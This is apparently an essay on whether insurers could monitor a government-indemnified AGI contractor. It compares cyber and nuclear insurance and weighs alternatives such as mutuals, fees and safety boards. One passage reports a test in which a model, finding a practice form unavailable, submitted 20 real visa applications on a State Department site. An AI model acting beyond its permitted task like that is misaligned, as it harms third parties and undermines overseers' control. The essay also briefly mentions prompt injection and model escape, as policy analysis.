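Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the history of cyber insurance. Companies seldom have to disclose harm caused by their AI systems, and the systems change so fast that old incidents may be little help in predicting new ones. Few insurers employ people who can examine an AI model, and experts do not agree on how to make one safe. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore predict that insurers will again set premiums by a company's size and industry, and may demand symbolic safeguards that help the company in court without preventing harm.

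AI insurers also face the risk that one fault could affect many clients at once, because most companies that use AI rely on models from a few developers, just as they rely on a few cloud providers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to respond by excluding the largest risks or limiting how much cover they sell. Schwarcz and Wolff are more hopeful about self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and could become frequent enough to study.

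They would rather have the government require companies to test their systems and report harm, though they admit that regulators will face many of the same difficulties. Trout similarly defends insurers by arguing that a government agency would struggle to judge the risk too, because most of the relevant experts work for AI companies. Trout suggests that insurers could start with conditions such as protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make an AI system misbehave.

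The comparison with cyber insurance fits best where thousands of businesses buy modest policies for the AI tools they use. It fits less well for a government's single AGI contractor, because an insurer with billions of dollars at stake in one client could afford to do far more than send a questionnaire. But that insurer would have even fewer past accidents to learn from.

### When an insurer is likely to monitor

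Trout's analysis helps explain why cyber insurers monitored so much less than ANI. Inspection makes most sense when an insurer has a few large clients with high policy limits. At typical cyber prices, a $1 million policy brings in $500 to $5,000 a year, which would pay for very little expert testing. A $500 million policy at the same rates would bring in $250,000 to $2.5 million. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

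A high limit also makes it risky for insurers to learn by trial and error. In a new market, they often sell small policies cheaply and learn about the risk from the claims, but they cannot do this if one claim could ruin them. Research on pollution insurance seems to fit this pattern. Trout reports that cover for frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for disasters such as oil spills appears to have reduced harm. Trout's evidence includes the Michigan fuel tank study, which did not compare insured owners with uninsured ones.

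Even sceptics agree that specialist insurers can be good at reducing losses. An insurer without competitors also has more reason to invest in prevention, because no rival can take the benefit. Trout cites a study of Swiss housing insurance in which monopoly insurers spent more on preventing losses. Those insurers were public, so a government insurer may be able to do this too.

The law also affects what an insurer does with its knowledge. Under a negligence rule, victims must show that a firm took too little care, and courts often judge this by what other firms in the industry do. An insurer can save money by keeping damaging evidence out of written records, as cyber insurers' lawyers did. An insurer that covers a whole industry might even oppose a new safety measure, because once some firms adopted it, courts could expect it of the others. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm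 it causes however careful it was. Hiding evidence of carelessness therefore saves the insurer much less, and preventing accidents is a better way to save money.

Finally, the insurer has to be able to trace a loss to its cause soon enough to act on it. If claims arrive decades later, the careless managers will have left and the firm may no longer exist, so a higher premium comes too late. An underwriter may also charge too little today and leave the claims to a successor. Cyber insurance may be getting worse in this respect, since Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) reports a shift towards complex third-party claims, which take longer to emerge or settle.

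A nuclear weapons plant insured on the terms ANI offered in 1998 would have met only some of these conditions. It would have been a large client with a specialist insurer, but the policy would have excluded weapons accidents, and many claims could have arrived decades after the exposure. ANI would probably still have inspected such a plant far more closely than a cyber insurer inspects a retailer.

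## An indemnified AGI operator: what monitoring would be lost

If a government hired a company to build or run AGI and promised to pay its liabilities, the company would be in much the same position as the Department of Energy's contractors. How much monitoring the public would lose depends partly on how closely insurers watch AI companies today. In late 2026 many insurers are trying to avoid insuring AI risks altogether.

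### AI insurance in late 2026

Insurers wrote most of today's business policies before generative AI became common, and the industry generally accepts that those policies cover it, but that may soon change. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Approval only gives an insurer the option to add an exclusion, so many clients will not know what coverage they have lost until they renew.

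CSIS applies a nine-part test that insurers use to judge whether they can insure a new risk, and concludes that generative AI fails three parts. The largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers cannot see what their clients are doing. An insurer often can't tell which models a client runs or whether its claimed safeguards exist.

A few specialist insurers do sell AI cover, but they limit it to $25 million to $50 million per client. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, can get somewhat more. OpenAI has reportedly been able to buy about $300 million, which is less than American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) provides for a single reactor site. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion the company agreed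 to pay to settle a copyright case.

Anthropic filed documents for a public share offering on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports the company's warning that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

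The warning about insurance matches how insurers have behaved, although a company that sells shares has a legal reason to list every possible danger, because investors may sue over one it left out. Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers have balked at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits that OpenAI and Anthropic face, even though these concern far smaller harms than the disasters experts warn about. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, and a $300 million policy would have covered about 3 percent of that.

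### Whether insurers inspect frontier developers

Some insurers have begun to examine AI systems before covering them. CSIS reports that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and that underwriters at Beazley ask clients structured questions about how they govern AI. The first example concerns a narrow product, and the second concerns businesses that use AI. An inspector judging a frontier developer would want to see how it trains and tests unreleased models, how it protects them from theft, and what has gone wrong so far.

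It is unclear whether any insurer has that kind of access. Insurance contracts are private, so an insurer could have negotiated it without telling anyone. But the premium might not pay for much monitoring. If the annual premium were 1 percent of the cover, a $300 million policy would bring in $3 million a year. Several insurers probably split a policy of that size, and each would need most of its share of the premium for claims and other expenses.

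Trout thinks inspection could be fairly cheap. Experts can attack a live AI system to find out how it fails, a practice called red-teaming, whereas nobody can safely test a reactor by provoking an accident. Trout also reports that cyber insurers have started to scan their clients' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires. CSIS is more critical of cyber insurance. It says the industry took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would let insurers discipline their clients.

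Both could be right, since a scan from outside can find an unprotected server but can't show whether employees follow the company's rules. Similarly, an outside insurer could test the models an AI developer sells, but AGI would presumably exist inside the company for some time before anyone could buy it.

Insurers also learn little from accidents that harm nobody. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during tests in May and August. The department processed none of them, so nobody had a claim to make, and an insurer that relied on claims would have missed the episode. Anthropic reported it to the government.

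### The government's position on liability

The Trump administration says it will not protect AI companies from liability. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged a House committee not to give them "a blank check on liability". He argued that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold the creators liable for what they build (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026).

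Bessent went further in a CNBC interview a few days later, saying that the government could not absolve AI companies and take over their responsibility, and that the companies could slow down whenever they wanted, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026).

Bessent told the committee that the companies were asking for a liability exemption, which was only partly true. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) quotes the essay's request for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law so that companies can discuss safety. Such a waiver would not stop victims from suing. OpenAI had come closer to what Bessent described when it backed an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for "critical harms", such as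 the death or serious injury of 100 or more people.

The administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but nobody knows how well that law will work. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that courts have set few precedents on how careful a developer must be or who pays when an AI agent causes harm while working for a customer. A House Democrat has proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

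The White House may be softening its position in one respect. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, the president's AI task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. The limit would apparently apply to regulators' penalties, so victims could presumably still sue.

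Bessent's argument against an exemption applies equally to an indemnity. The company would avoid paying for the harm in both cases, although an indemnity would compensate victims with public money while an exemption would leave them to bear their own losses. But his statements do not bind a later administration, and an agency could indemnify a defence contractor without a new law.

### An indemnity by contract

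Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorise defence-related agencies to sign or amend contracts without following many of the usual rules, if this would help national defence. Agencies have long used it to indemnify contractors for "unusually hazardous" work, which need not involve explosives or radiation. In 1998, for example, the Secretary of the Army used it to indemnify the manufacturer of the military's anthrax vaccine.

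Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, a contractor seeking indemnity must describe the hazard and list all its insurance against it. The agency head must approve the indemnity, and the contract must define the risk covered. The agency can agree to indemnify the contractor without first getting the money from Congress, and the law sets no fixed limit on what the agency may have to pay.

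AGI work might well qualify for indemnification. A developer would have to show that the work was unusually dangerous and that insurance was inadequate, and Anthropic has already told investors something close to both. The agency and the company would then have to agree on how to define the danger. If the contract covered only harm from a system that escaped human control, the company would still be liable for harm from a stolen model or faulty software. A broader definition would leave it liable for very little.

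An indemnity under Public Law 85-804 differs from the one DOE gives its nuclear contractors. DOE must grant its indemnity, whereas an agency can refuse this one or demand better safeguards first. The standard clause also covers only losses that insurance does not, and the contractor pays its own deductibles. If the contractor later reduces its insurance, the government does not make up the difference. An insurer could therefore still cover losses up to the point where the government's indemnity begins.

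The clause is about as lenient on serious misconduct, though. If senior managers act in bad faith, the company loses its protection for damage to its own property and for most government claims, but the government still pays for the company's liability to outsiders.

A defence contractor may also have some protection without an indemnity. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from certain lawsuits over equipment they had built to precise government specifications. It is unclear how this protection would apply to an AGI system, because nobody could specify its behaviour so precisely.

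In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. It asked for multiyear contracts with AI companies and priority access to supplies, but its recommendation did not address indemnity or insurance.

### From private laboratory to government contractor

Suppose a private AI laboratory sells its models to businesses, then takes on a secret defence contract, obtains an indemnity for that work, and finally works only for the government.

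| Stage | Who can demand access | Who prices the risk | Who sets conditions | Who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | Insurers, investors, large customers | Insurers and investors | Insurers, customers, regulators | Insurers, investors, customers |
| Secret contract added | The agency, for the secret work | Insurers and investors, with less information | The agency, for the secret work | The agency, as well as those above |
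| Indemnity granted | The agency, plus insurers for anything they still cover | Nobody, for the indemnified risk | Mainly the agency | The agency; insurers to less effect |
| Government work only | The agency and its overseers | Nobody | The agency | The agency or the laboratory |

*A hypothetical sequence under American law.*

At first the laboratory's insurers can ask new questions every year before they renew. They can also leave, but the laboratory can keep operating without insurance if no law or customer requires it. Ships, by contrast, need liability insurance to use nearly all major oil terminals. According to CSIS, this is how the American and European governments kept Iranian oil off most of the world's tankers in 2012, by cutting off the ships' insurance.

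Investors have far more money in the laboratory than its insurers do, and they may push it to be more cautious or less. They would lose heavily if a huge court award bankrupted the company, but they also want it to beat its rivals. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position.

An insurer would reasonably ask whether the new work made a large claim more likely, but because the contract is secret, the laboratory could not lawfully show it the evidence. The insurer would then probably exclude the work, as ANI proposed to exclude nuclear weapons work in 1998. The laboratory's shareholders would bear a risk they could neither insure nor examine, which would give the company a strong reason to ask for an indemnity.

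When the laboratory applies for indemnity, government officials have to do something like underwriting. They consider the hazard, look at the available insurance and decide whether to accept the risk. But they charge no premium, and they might not repeat this review. An insurance policy normally expires after a year, whereas the standard government indemnity lasts as long as the contract and continues to protect the contractor for that work afterwards.

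Once the laboratory works only for the government, it has no commercial customers who can leave, and it may let its liability policies lapse. The agency that wants the AGI system now pays for the work and any accidents, and sets the safety conditions. The same agency might also receive reports of failures across the industry. Hoefer reports that the White House task force has put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing how AI companies report incidents to the government. If the Pentagon also ran the AGI project, it would have the same conflict of interest that DOE has at its weapons sites.

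The laboratory could still refuse to continue, and its employees could resign or go to Congress. Neither would have an insurer's financial reason to act early.

### How much of the incentive comes from the insurer

The laboratory would lose more than its insurer's monitoring. Suppose it has $60 billion in assets, and each year there is a 1% chance that its system will cause $20 billion of harm that courts would make it pay for. A precaution that costs $50 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%.

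| Arrangement | Loss that falls on the laboratory and its insurers | Laboratory's yearly saving from the precaution | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, with $300 million of cover | $20 billion | $100 million | Accepts |
| Indemnity above $300 million of cover | $300 million | $1.5 million | Declines |
| Indemnity above $12 billion of cover | $12 billion | $60 million | Accepts |
| Indemnity for the whole loss | $0 | $0 | Declines |

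*The insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay and can see whether the laboratory takes the precaution. The laboratory pays its own premiums.*

In the first row, lower premiums account for only $1.5 million of the saving. The other $98.5 million comes from protecting the laboratory's own assets, which it could lose after an accident. So at today's coverage limits, most of the incentive that an indemnity removes comes from the risk to those assets, and keeping the insurer would do little to replace it. Insurers would have to provide more than $10 billion of cover, over 30 times what OpenAI has reportedly been able to buy, before lower premiums alone could justify the precaution.

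The first row probably overstates how careful private companies would be. It assumes that managers know the danger and that courts would hold the company responsible, which is far from settled. Managers who thought the danger was only a third of its true size would expect to save less than $35 million and would decline the precaution even without an indemnity. Trout suspects the companies most willing to race ahead are the ones that most underestimate the danger.

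### The insurer that might have developed

An indemnity today would probably end only a modest amount of monitoring. Apart from whatever they have negotiated in private, insurers monitor developers mainly by asking questions at renewal and threatening to withdraw a policy that covers much less than the possible harm. An indemnity would remove even less monitoring if a large developer insured itself through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent company. Trout expects large AI companies to use captives when they cannot buy enough cover, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks, and considers captives too dependent on their owners to be a real check.

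The greater loss may be monitoring by insurers that do not exist yet. If AI companies had to buy billions of dollars of cover, insurers would have a reason to hire people who understand the models, to test the systems and to insist on safeguards. As Trout points out, insurers could stop spending money on monitoring if the danger turned out to be negligible.

An early indemnity would make such an insurer less likely to appear. ANI had little chance of selling policies to DOE contractors that already had free cover, and an AI insurer would face the same problem. There are also few frontier developers, so a specialist insurer could lose much of its potential income if even one became an indemnified contractor.

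If AGI arrives within a few years and AI insurance takes as long to mature as cyber insurance did, the government would lose no useful monitoring by indemnifying the project now. Nuclear insurers moved much faster, but they wanted the business and were already organising before the law required anyone to buy their policies. Insurers are mostly responding to AI by adding exclusions for it.

### Someone outside the chain of command

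Many people would check an AGI project's work, but most would answer to someone who wanted the system finished. The agency's inspectors would report to its leaders, and the laboratory's safety staff would report to managers whose contract depended on progress. An insurer's engineer would work for a company that would gain nothing from an early finish and could lose a lot from an accident.

Competition makes the insurer's independence more valuable. Trout points out that AI companies are racing for an enormous market, and that each pays the full cost of its safety research while its rivals share the benefit. A single national project could reduce these pressures at home, but it could also add the fear that another country would build AGI first. A government official would feel that fear as strongly as the contractor.

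An insurer's price could also be useful to Congress. If the premium doubled in a year, members would know that something had changed and could ask why, even if the technical details had to stay secret. A government indemnity has no price, so members would not get this signal.

The insurer's influence would depend on what happened if it withdrew. Under the standard clause, the laboratory would have to bear any loss its old policy would have covered, so it would have some reason to keep the insurer satisfied. But Public Law 85-804 also lets an agency amend the contract and take on more of the risk itself. The agency would be most tempted to do so when it needed the system urgently, which might also be when the insurer was most worried. Maywood's insurance pool could credibly threaten to withdraw because the county sheriff could take over the city's policing, but a country with only one AGI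 project would have no substitute for it.

### Access, expertise and capital

An insurer's engineers would need security clearances to inspect a secret project. The government could grant these, as it does for contractors' employees, but it could also revoke them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a legal right to information but could not stop DOE from refusing it documents in 2026. A private insurer that was refused information could at least decline to renew the policy.

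Even with access, the engineers might not know what to look for, because experts agree so little on what makes an AI model safe. Nuclear insurers managed to estimate how often accidents would happen across a whole industry, but an AGI project would require judging whether one particular system was safe to run, which is harder.

Capital is the hardest problem to solve. Trout recounts that after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the government had to support the market. As a guide to how bad an AI catastrophe could be, Trout uses the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The government would have to bear most of a loss that large, whatever the contract's terms.

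### Losses that would destroy the insurer

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent a disaster only to the extent that it would have to pay for it. If it sells the laboratory a $500 million policy, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $1 billion of harm, it should expect to pay an average of $500,000 a year. If there is an equal chance that the system kills everyone, the insurer should expect to pay nothing for that, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim.

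A rational insurer would therefore charge for the smaller accident and ignore the larger. Much the same is true of a disaster that bankrupted the insurer or closed the courts, since the insurer's owners cannot lose more than they have invested. Liability does not give the laboratory an incentive to prevent extinction either, so the indemnity would not remove one.

Insurers could still reduce the larger danger by accident. If the same weak security would let a criminal steal a model or let the model copy itself to outside computers, an insurer worried about theft would demand a fix that also made the model's escape less likely. But the insurer would have no financial reason to fund research on dangers that only a far more capable system would pose, or to ask for a delay while others did that research.

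### Unlawful use by the government

The government could also cause harm by using AGI as it intends, for example to spy on political opponents or to help a president stay in office unlawfully. An insurer looking for accidents would find none in these cases, because the system would be doing what the government wanted.

Police insurers press departments to stop some unlawful conduct because courts make towns pay for it. A national AGI project would expose an insurer to much less liability. The federal government generally decides when people may sue it, and a contractor that followed its instructions might share some of that protection. People under secret surveillance may never find out, so they may never sue. Courts also have no obvious way to compensate a country for a stolen election.

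An insurer could refuse to cover unlawful uses, but this would protect the insurer's money more than the public. Its safety advice could even make matters worse, because making the laboratory's system more secure and reliable would also make it more useful to an official who wanted to abuse it.

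## What could replace the insurer in an AGI project

A government that indemnified an AGI contractor could still have outsiders inspect the work, price its risks or report on them. There are several proposals for doing this, mostly designed for private AI developers. Each would restore part of what an insurer does, but all would be harder to run in a secret project with a single contractor.

### A private layer beneath the indemnity

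The government could promise to pay only for losses above a set amount, such as $500 million, and make the contractor insure the losses below it. Nuclear reactor owners already have to buy such insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed the nuclear model for private AI developers. A developer would be liable for a catastrophe however careful it had been, and victims could sue nobody else. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance. Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay from its own assets, but thinks that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less work without making them more careful.

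*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) also argues for compulsory insurance, but only against harms that private insurers can afford to pay for. The policy would cover the developer's whole operation for a year at a time. A large new training run would prompt the insurer to review its terms, so in an AGI project it would reassess the risk before each major step. Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. In a secret project, the insurer could presumably give its assessment to members of Congress with the right clearances.

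A private layer of insurance would restore most of the insurer's role, because someone outside the government would lose money after an accident. But giving the insurer access to a secret project would be difficult. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a partial solution. Governments run classified tests of frontier models, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they could share summary scores with insurers. An insurer could then price part of the danger without seeing the secret work. But if the government owned the project, it would be supplying the scores while wanting the insurance to be cheap.

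The contractor might also get around the requirement by buying the policy from its own captive insurer, which would have little reason to challenge its parent company. Captives are already spreading in the industry, and *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes how data centres use them for physical risks. Trout would not let captives satisfy an insurance requirement. Trout also expects insurers to exclude catastrophes from compulsory policies wherever they are allowed to, so the law would have to specify which disasters a policy must cover.

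Insurers may refuse to sell $500 million of cover to one AI company, since OpenAI has reportedly bought only about $300 million. An insurer would also have no financial reason to worry about losses above that $500 million, though Weil argues that many of the same precautions prevent both small and large accidents. Weil's example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It exposed weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, problems that could also lead to a much worse accident.

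### What an inspection result is worth

Suppose an insurer sells the contractor $500 million of cover and charges 8 percent, or $40 million a year. That rate is far higher than the roughly 0.3 percent the average nuclear site pays. But Trout expects insurers to demand more than 10 percent for catastrophic AI risks, fill the policy with exclusions, or refuse to sell it.

Catastrophe bonds offer a second check on the 8 percent. Investors in these bonds collect interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose bonds for AI disasters and guess that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 percent a year. Investors would want that 2 percent back, plus four to six times as much again because the risk is so uncertain, for a total of 10 to 14 percent. The extra on older catastrophe bonds has been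 roughly two to five times the expected loss. An extra of three times would give 8 percent, so the rate is plausible but perhaps optimistic for something as new as AGI.

If a bad inspection raises the rate by a fifth, to 9.6 percent, the premium rises by $8 million. That is enough to justify the $3 million precaution in the first section's example, provided the contractor pays the premium itself. The premium could also pay for serious inspection, since a tenth of it would employ ten specialists at $400,000 each.

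But a government contract may well reimburse the premium, as DOE expected to do for its contractors in the 1990s. The table shows how much of the $8 million would then reach the contractor.

| What the government reimburses | Contractor pays after an ordinary inspection | Contractor pays after a bad inspection | Cost of the bad result to the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40 million | $48 million | $8 million |
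| The whole premium | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Half the premium | $20 million | $24 million | $4 million |
| A fixed $40 million | $0 | $8 million | $8 million |

*Illustrative figures for a $500 million policy at 8 percent, rising to 9.6 percent after a bad inspection.*

With full reimbursement, the contractor has no financial reason to care what the inspectors find. If it pays half the premium, it saves $4 million by passing the inspection, so it will spend $3 million to pass. Its share has to be at least 37.5 percent, because below that it would save less than $3 million.

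If the contractor had to bear half the premium, it would probably ask for a higher fee to cover its $20 million. A fixed allowance avoids this. The government pays $40 million whatever the insurer charges, and the contractor pays any excess or keeps whatever is left over. With only one contractor, though, there is no industry average to base the allowance on. The contractor would argue for a generous figure, and the government would have to resist raising the allowance every time the premium went up.

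The contract would probably reimburse safety spending too. A contractor that paid even a small share of its premium would then ask for every precaution that lowered it, since the government would be paying for the precautions. The agency would have to decide whether to fund each one. It could compare the cost with the full $8 million saving, but it might also refuse a precaution that would delay the project.

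Even $8 million is little to a frontier developer. Reti and Weil say these companies already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. So a private layer would probably influence the project more through the insurer's conditions and threat to leave than through its price.

### A mutual of AI developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company propose that frontier AI companies insure one another. Their mutual would enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of members' incidents, and pool money for safety research. They doubt that lawsuits can do the same, because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong.

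Mutual insurers that help their members prevent losses are much older than nuclear power. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes how Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and taught them how to prevent fires. For AI, Trout and colleagues take as their model NEIL, the reactor owners' mutual. They would involve ordinary insurers for their expertise but expect developers to supply most of the capital, which would help with the shortage of private cover.

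A mutual also has a particular reason to pay for safety research. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout explains this with fire insurance. Someone who makes their house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for that, whereas an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood saves money on all the houses. A mutual that covered every developer would likewise benefit from research that made all their models safer.

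All this depends on the mutual having several members. If the government's contractor is the only AGI developer in the country, its mutual would have one member and would be a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Only the contractor's own staff would review its incidents.

If other developers stayed in business, the contractor could remain in a mutual with them, but they would need a financial reason to watch it. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, suggests one for private companies. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest, and the riskier ones would pay more. A formula might estimate each company's riskiness from its computing power and AI revenue.

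A full state indemnity would leave the other developers nothing to pay, so their layer would have to come before the government's. Suppose an insurer covers the contractor's first $500 million, four other developers share the next $4 billion equally, and the government pays for anything above $4.5 billion. Each of the four could then lose $1 billion in an accident at the contractor's laboratory, which is 125 times the $8 million at stake in a bad inspection.

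The contractor's competitors would certainly want to inspect the laboratory, but the government would be very unlikely to let them into its most secret project. Without access, they could fairly object to paying for accidents they had no chance to prevent. Their advice would also be suspect, because a company that had lost the contract might be glad to see the winner delayed. Reactor owners can more easily send staff into one another's plants because their work is not secret in this way.

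A mutual is therefore better suited to the period before a government takes over AGI development, or to a government project that hires several laboratories. Two contractors with clearances could at least review each other's incidents, though they might be too lenient, since each would know that the other would later review its own.

### A fee for the indemnity

The government could bear the whole risk and charge the contractor for doing so. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory indemnity programme for developers that train models above a certain size. A developer would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. Trout has in mind disasters that no insurer could pay for, including human extinction.

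Governments have charged for indemnities before, but crudely. Under an earlier version of the Price-Anderson Act, a commercial reactor's fee was its maximum power output multiplied by a fixed rate. Trout points out that the owner could lower the fee only by designing a smaller reactor, not by running it more carefully. The fuel tank study suggests that prices do more good when they reflect how dangerous each site is.

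In Trout's programme, a government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts surveyed every year would estimate how likely it was. The experts would include the developers' staff, who know the most but have a reason to say the risk is low. Trout would reward honest answers with a scoring method, the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers and predicts how the others will answer, and an answer earns a bonus if it is more common than predicted.

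Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a certain disaster next year is above 1 in 1,000. The experts predict on average that 25 percent will say yes, but 40 percent do, so those who said yes get the bonus. People who sincerely hold an opinion have reason to think that others underestimate how common it is, so they have the best chance of a bonus if they answer honestly, as long as most others do too.

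A prediction market, where people bet on future events, is another way to collect such estimates. But someone who correctly bet on a catastrophe might wait decades for the money, or not survive to collect it. Trout's survey can pay experts immediately because it compares their answers with one another rather than with the outcome. For the same reason, it does not penalise experts who are all sincerely wrong.

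To stop a developer from lowering its own fee by giving low estimates, Trout suggests excluding its estimates from the calculation and making sure that most of the experts are independent. In a secret AGI project, the independent experts would know little about the system. The survey could still help because an engineer with a clearance could report a number without revealing the secret information behind it. But engineers might not answer frankly if they thought their managers could identify them.

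The contractor would pay the fee before any accident, so the fee could reflect the risk of extinction, which an insurer would ignore. If the experts put the chance of a $200 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year, the fee for that disaster alone would be $200 million a year. A safety measure that halved the chance would save the contractor $100 million a year, far more than the $8 million that depended on the private insurer's inspection.

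The contractor would ignore even a fee of this size if the government reimbursed it, because the money would go from the agency to the contractor and back to the Treasury. A fixed allowance would solve this problem too. Even with full reimbursement, the agency would have to find $200 million in its budget and explain any increase to Congress, unless Congress gave it more money, as some cities do when their police departments exceed their budgets for claims.

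Trout would spend the fees on safety research and let developers influence which projects to support. He would use a formula called quadratic financing, which gives a project more public money when more developers contribute to it. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, but if one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. If an AGI project had only one contractor, someone else would have to choose the research.

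Whoever set the fee would need to be independent of the agency that wanted the system. If the Pentagon ran the project, the Treasury might set the fee, but both answer to the president. A president in a hurry could press the Treasury for a low estimate, and nobody there would lose money if it proved wrong.

### A safety board set up by law

Congress could create a board for AGI like the one that oversees safety at defence nuclear sites. Weil prefers insurers for most risks but would keep "targeted public oversight" of dangers that premiums don't reflect, and the board could provide that oversight. The board's engineers would work at the laboratory, examine training plans and test results, and investigate incidents that harmed nobody. The board would publish what it safely could and send the rest to the congressional committees that handle secret work.

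Like the nuclear board, a body that replaced the insurer could consider disasters of any size but could not charge the contractor for ignoring its advice. It could also look for unlawful government use of the system.

DOE recently refused to give the nuclear board documents, and vacancies left the board with a single member. A law creating an AGI board would need to prevent both problems. To avoid vacancies, Congress could let members stay until their successors arrived. It could also let the board sue over a refusal, but a court might take months to decide, and an AI project could change a great deal in that time. A faster remedy would be to withhold part of the contractor's fee automatically until the board received what it asked for.

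Congress would also have to decide whether the board could stop work. The nuclear board can only advise. An AGI board might be able to order a pause of, say, 30 days, which the president could cancel only by giving Congress a written reason. The project could still continue in an emergency, but the president would have to take responsibility for overruling the board.

Staffing a board would be hard, because AI companies compete for the same experts and can pay them much more. Weil's broader objection to relying on public bodies is that a government would have much less need for private inspectors if it could reliably assemble people who understood frontier AI and could resist pressure from powerful companies. That is a good argument against depending on a board alone, but it is weaker for a secret government project, where a private inspector would need the government's permission to enter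 the building.

### Independent evaluators

Some outside organisations already examine AI models. Reti and Weil name METR and Apollo Research, safety organisations that have developed ways to test whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether it reliably does what its developers intend. The newer AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute aims to advance the auditing of frontier AI.

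An evaluator can find a danger before it harms anyone, when an insurer would not yet have any claims to learn from. But the evaluator sees only what the developer chooses to show, unless a law or contract gives the evaluator a right of access.

A developer may also have good reasons to withhold some evidence from a published report, because it could help competitors or criminals. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator's judgment of evidence they could not see. A government would have even stronger reasons to censor a report on a secret AGI project, and might classify all of it.

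Several American lawmakers want to make outside evaluation routine. Weil reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has created a pilot programme in which the state may approve up to five such organisations. Under these plans the developer usually chooses and pays its evaluator. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were under pressure to be lenient because they competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated.

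Supporters of these plans often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods and is now funded by manufacturers. Weil answers that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, and that it built its reputation while working for insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned. Manufacturers can fund the tests today because their customers don't want dangerous appliances. An AGI project's only customer would be the government, and many of its possible victims would be third parties.

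Some proposals would also give developers a reason to seek a good evaluation. A California bill that failed this year would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. An indemnified contractor already has that protection, so it would have little reason to seek certification unless the government required it in the contract.

### Pricing disaster scenarios

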